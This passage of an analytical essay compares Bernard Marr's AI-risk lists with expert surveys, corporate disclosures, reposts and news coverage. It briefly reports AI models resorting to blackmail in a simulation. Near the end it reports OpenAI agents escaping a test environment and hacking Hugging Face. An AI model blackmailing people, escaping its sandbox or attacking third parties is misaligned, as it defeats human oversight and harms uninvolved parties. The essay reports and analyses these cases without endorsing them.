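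A separate question avoids this last problem by letting all the experts choose up to three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent. Both also rank high on severity, so their position doesn't depend on who rated them. Fewer than a third of the experts chose any single risk, so they had no consensus for Marr to miss.

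#### AI that pursues its own goals

The definition of "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from "malicious human actors" as well as from misaligned systems and technical failures. It would cover a terrorist who used an obedient chatbot to design a weapon. The 21.5 percent therefore can't be read as the experts' estimate of the danger from AI that turns against people.

The survey has a separate category for that, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or AI misalignment for short. On average, the experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 9 percent with mitigations, a drop of 8 points from about 17 percent under business as usual. That is roughly the same as for competitive dynamics. But the experts disagreed sharply. Some thought misalignment implausible in current systems, and one wrote that AI tools cannot yet create their own goals. Others considered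 it unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened. Some specialists share Marr's view that the risk is "perhaps fanciful", but a risk of about one in six within five years is not distant or fanciful.

### Marr's seven and the experts' 24

The experts started answering the month after Marr's list appeared, so he could not have seen their results. The next table matches his entries with the closest categories. For risks without a published figure, it gives a range of 5 to 10 percent, since only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent.

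| Marr's entry in 2025 | Closest of the 24 risks | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Environmental harm | Environmental harm | 12% |
| Surveillance | Loss of privacy; disinformation and influence, which includes malicious surveillance | 5–10% |
| Weaponization | Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Intellectual property theft | Devaluation of human creativity (a loose match) | 5–10% |
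| Misinformation | Disinformation and influence; loss of consensus reality | 5–10% |
| AI Will Hurt Us | AI misalignment; part of dangerous capabilities | 9%; 12% |

Marr's list includes three of the five risks that experts expect to stay above 10 percent, and part of a fourth. The experts' ratings also support his decision to add environmental harm, though they come from only 34 people.

Marr does worse on the five most severe risks. Weaponization is a clear match, and "AI Will Hurt Us" covers some of the dangerous capabilities. His misinformation entry differs from the experts' "false information" because he writes about deliberate campaigns to cause disruption, while their category is about AI that misleads people inadvertently. He leaves out competitive dynamics and power centralization.

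The omission of competition matters because competition affects the other risks. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for business readers from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Burnham suggests managers ask whether competitive pressure is making their firms deploy AI faster than they can update their rules for using it.

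The 2026 essay is closer to the experts' views. Marr brings back the concentration of power as a risk and describes how rivalry prevents companies from slowing down. He also discusses emotional dependence, which falls under the experts' category of overreliance. They ranked that category 20th for severity but eighth among their main concerns, perhaps because the severity scale has no column for psychological harm.

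Marr and the experts disagree more about who should act. In the essay, he writes that managing the risks "isn't a challenge for technology or technologists", and that it would be a "disastrous mistake" to expect AI engineers to solve the problem. He says everyone has a part to play, including ordinary users. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all the risks, and rated governments and regulators about as high. They gave members of the public affected by AI only 2 or 3 on most of the risks. Engineers decide what a model can do and when it is safe enough to release, and users have no comparable influence, though Marr has a point that engineers cannot settle questions of law or employment.

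### What large companies acknowledge

Many large businesses, the audience Marr writes for, do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 companies for the same 24 risks. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and counted each company in the second group nine times to estimate results for the top 1,000. About 62 percent of the top 1,000 acknowledged none of the risks, compared with 32 percent of the 100 largest.

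These results reflect what companies say in public, which can differ from what they do. A firm may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention one and do nothing about it. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company.

Of the 100 largest companies, 41 percent mentioned discrimination, more than any other risk. Marr dropped it from his list in 2025. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 35 percent. Only 3 percent mentioned inequality and unemployment, the category closest to the first entry on his list, and 16 percent mentioned environmental harm. A manager would learn more about these last two subjects from Marr than from most corporate reports.

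But none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralization in their reports, the same two risks missing from Marr's list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that would harm the public. That cannot explain Marr's omissions, since he had no company finances to protect and had covered both subjects before.

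Misalignment hardly appears either. Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, even though experts consider such developers the most responsible for dealing with it. Seventy-one of the 100 companies described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk the measure was meant to prevent.

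## Where the lists are reposted, reported and cited

No view count for any of the lists appears to be public, so it is unknown how many managers or other readers they have reached. Marr publishes them in Forbes and on his own site, and he promotes his work through newsletters, social media and SlideShare, a site for sharing presentations. Forbes must have counted readers, since it paid contributors by traffic for years, but those figures are private. The public evidence consists of Marr's follower numbers, scattered reposts and a press report that stated one of his warnings more strongly than he did.

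### Followers and readers

Marr claims a combined following of 5 million people across his social media channels and newsletters, but 4 million further down the same page. The lower number is probably out of date, because it appears in text that describes *Generative AI in Practice* as his latest book, while the biography with the higher number also lists *AI Strategy*. A German biography on the page gives over 2 million social media followers and 1 million newsletter subscribers.

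The 5 million figure also appears with Marr's copy of the 2018 list, which is dated 2021. The site evidently puts his current biography on old articles, so the figure doesn't show how large his audience was when they came out.

A combined following also counts accounts rather than people, so someone who follows Marr on two networks and subscribes to a newsletter may count three times, even if they never open anything he sends. A particular list would have had 5,000 readers among these followers if one in a thousand read it, and 500,000 if one in ten did. Its total readership could also exceed the combined following, because people can find a Forbes article through a search engine without following Marr.

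### Who reposts the lists

The World Economic Forum carried Marr's *Is artificial intelligence the biggest threat to jobs?* (2014) on its website in December 2014, but the known reposts of his lists are on smaller sites or in library catalogues. He wrote in the article that intelligent machines were replacing jobs "at an alarming rate", and called this "a real threat to society and the human race". His example was the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which he said was installing 30,000 robots a year. This makes it odder that he left jobs off his list four years later.

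The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, reposted a fragment of Marr's 2018 list on its blog. The fragment contains the misalignment passage, with its self-driving car example, and the heading "Discrimination" with no text under it. Marr very likely took the example from the Future of Life Institute, which is also concerned with existential risk. If so, the example passed from one such organisation to another through a business column, without the argument the institute had based on it.

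The fifteen-risk list of June 2023 has spread further. The Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere (MAHB), a Stanford-based network that works on environmental and social threats to civilisation, lists Marr's article (2023) in its online library. The entry contains his opening lines, a link to Forbes and a disclaimer that views on the site do not necessarily reflect MAHB's position. MAHB's connection to Stanford does not make the entry an endorsement by the university. The choice of article is slightly surprising, since the fifteen risks do not include environmental harm.

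Marr's article is also in what appears to be an exhibit by a library-science course at the University of Denver, which catalogues it as a 13-page PDF. Its subject terms include bias, transparency, data privacy, misinformation and digital literacy. None refers to weapons, the arms race or existential risk, so someone browsing the exhibit by subject would not see that the article also covers threats to humanity.

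OODA Loop, a news and analysis site on security and technology, has excerpted two of the lists, with pointers to the full articles. The excerpt from the 2023 list covers transparency and the start of the entry on bias. The one from the 2025 list reproduces Marr's opening and his entry on jobs. His entry on weapons would have been a more obvious choice for a security site, so OODA Loop probably just copied from the top. MAHB also used the opening. Marr did not rank his entries in either article, but excerpts taken from the top repeat transparency and jobs and omit the risks at the end, including existential risk and runaway AI.

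#### A rewrite that kept the mistakes

In August 2023 a blog published *WHY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE IS DANGEROUS?*, which has the same fifteen risks as Marr's June list, in the same order, and does not name him. The blog probably copied his list, because it repeats his mistakes. Both call the AI laboratories addressed by the pause letter "intelligence labs", refer to "a Stanford University study" without a title or date, and end their quotation from the letter at the same optimistic sentence about an "AI summer".

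The rewording changed some of the claims. Marr had said there was evidence that AI and other new technologies would create more jobs than they eliminate. In the blog's version, they will "also generate new job opportunities", which is a weaker claim. The entry on existential risk became more dramatic about both the promise and the danger of AGI. It now begins by describing AGI as an "exciting and transformative possibility", then adds that the stakes "couldn't be higher", and it omits Marr's description of the worry as long-term.

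Code for Life USA's *AI risk*, a short web page giving five reasons why AI can be dangerous, uses the first sentence of Marr's transparency entry almost word for word, also without credit. Copies like these make his influence hard to measure, because a search for his name will miss them and their readers don't know he wrote the text.

### Are the lists cited in research?

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web turn up no journal article, thesis or official report that cites one of the lists. This is weak evidence that none exists, because such searches mostly match titles and abstracts and can easily miss bibliography entries. The closest find is the reference list at Charles Darwin University, which includes Marr's 2019 companion article on the negative impacts of AI. It appears beside a paper from *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, and a Brookings Institution report.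 The references are on a separate page, so it isn't clear which claim Marr's article was meant to support.

Researchers would have little reason to cite the lists as evidence, because Marr collects no data of his own. Someone writing about AI and employment would do better to cite the World Economic Forum's surveys directly. Researchers could still cite the lists as examples of how popular writers present AI, or in an introduction to show that people are worried.

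### How UNILAD Tech retold the 2025 list

UNILAD Tech, a technology news site from the British publisher LADbible Group, reported on Marr's seven "terrifying" risks on 19 August 2025. The copy on Marr's own site is dated a week later, so UNILAD Tech must have worked from the Forbes version, which may differ slightly from that copy.

The largest change is to the last risk, which UNILAD Tech presents as Marr's fear of AI gaining "sentience", the capacity to have experiences. Marr does not use the word. He comes closest when he begins the entry with *Frankenstein*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* as warnings about giving our creations "the power of thought". In the next sentence he says the gulf between fiction and reality "still seems uncrossable". He goes on to describe a "runaway AI", but a program that rewrote its own code and became impossible to stop would fit that description even if it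 had no experiences.

Marr is also mostly reporting other people's concern. He writes that many leading researchers have called for safeguards, and his own verdict is "perhaps fanciful". Someone who learned of the list from UNILAD Tech would think he personally feared conscious machines.

UNILAD Tech also adds timelines for human extinction. Marr's article contains none, nor does it use the word "extinction". His few remarks about timing concern other risks. He says there is no way to predict how much AI might know about our lives in "a few short years", and he reports a fear that lethal autonomous weapons are "just a matter of time". UNILAD Tech's "super soldiers" are not in his article either. The machines he describes in the war in Ukraine are robot dogs that do reconnaissance and carry supplies.

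Readers of a report about Marr's list could easily credit him with a forecast of extinction that he never made. Such forecasts do exist, and journalists often add context from other sources. But the additions all make the list more alarming.

Marr is partly responsible for his list being turned into a story about sentience, because he put his caveats where a hurried reader would miss them. He calls the risks "terrifying" in his title, and his last heading, "AI Will Hurt Us", is a flat prediction that the paragraph beneath it doesn't support. The films encourage readers to imagine a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. A heading such as "AI that people can't control" would have been harder to misread that way.

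### How typical is Marr's selection?

Built In, an American site for technology news and jobs, has a comparable page that it revises instead of replacing. The page once had 12 entries. Global HR Community's repost, *14 Risks and Dangers of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, shows that it had 14 by April 2025. The January 2026 version, *18 Risks and Dangers of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, has 18 and is credited to Thomas. Other sites repost Built In too, which suggests that Marr's reposts reflect general interest in such lists more than his own influence.

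All seven of Marr's risks from 2025 have a counterpart among Built In's 18, including intellectual property and environmental harm. Eleven of his 15 from June 2023 also have one, and a twelfth, the arms race, is mentioned in Built In's entry on autonomous weapons. Built In also covers subjects missing from Marr's main lists, such as child safety, sexual images made without consent, and financial crashes caused by trading algorithms.

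Built In has no separate entry for the concentration of power or for competition between developers, the two risks that Marr dropped in 2025 and that the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed among the five most severe. Two lists are too few to prove a pattern, but both risks are hard to present in a short entry. A race between developers is harder to picture than a deepfake or a lost job.

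Thomas gives more examples and sources than Marr does. He reports that Google had indexed an estimated 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok, and he makes clear that AI models resorted to blackmail in a simulation, a detail Marr left out. But one of his sourced figures is misleading. He writes that AI is expected to "contribute to the creation of 170 million new jobs by 2030". That is the World Economic Forum's total for all causes, and AI accounts for only a small part of it.

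In Built In's entry on loss of control, headed "Uncontrollable Self-Aware AI", Thomas treats consciousness and escape from human control as a single worry. UNILAD Tech's use of "sentience" was therefore an example of a common confusion in popular writing about AI.

#### What the news covers

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured which AI risks news organisations report. They started with about 1.2 million English-language online articles from January 2022 to October 2024 containing AI-related keywords, and kept those from national news outlets with a political bias rating. Paywalls and dead links prevented them from downloading most of these, leaving 42,853 articles. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that described effects of AI and to summarise each negative effect, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles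 in 27 countries.

Societal risks came first with 31.1 percent, followed by legal and rights-related risks with 19.2 percent. Existential risks had 3.5 percent and environmental risks 1.2 percent. The next table compares these last two percentages with the space those risks get on the lists.

| Source | Existential risk or loss of control | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| News in 27 countries, 2022–2024 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
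| Marr, June 2023 | 1 of 15 entries (7%) | None |
| Marr, August 2025 | 1 of 7 entries (14%) | 1 of 7 entries (14%) |
| Built In, January 2026 | 1 of 18 entries (6%) | 1 of 18 entries (6%) |

The list format accounts for much of why Marr seems to give both subjects far more attention in 2025 than the news did. Any risk on a list of seven takes up a seventh of it, even if the author calls it fanciful. The news figures count how often a risk comes up, so a common subject can outnumber a rare one by any margin. The comparison does show that a reader of Marr's list is more likely to come across these two subjects than someone who reads a few news stories about AI.

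The news figures also have limits. Allaham and colleagues used only articles in English, even from countries where most people read the news in other languages. They lost about three quarters of their selected articles when downloading them, and outlets with paywalls may cover AI differently from free ones. GPT-4o scored 0.82 out of 1 at recognising which articles described an effect of AI, in a test on 300 articles that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. That is good enough for a broad ranking, and such errors would not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 31.1 and 3.5 percent.

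The study also ends in October 2024, and coverage has since changed. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), an ABC News explainer from September, starts with AI that escapes human oversight, the subject Marr had put last a year earlier. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned of serious dangers. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. About 700 agents then hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete the test. The developers had removed safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

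The experts in the explainer disagreed about the risk of catastrophe. Peter Slattery, who worked on the expert survey, gave some credence to the idea that self-improving AI could cause one, though he saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether such self-improvement is feasible. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the media gave existential risk more attention than its likelihood warranted, because shortages of chips and good data hold AI back. He found it more plausible that a person would use AI to make a biological weapon.
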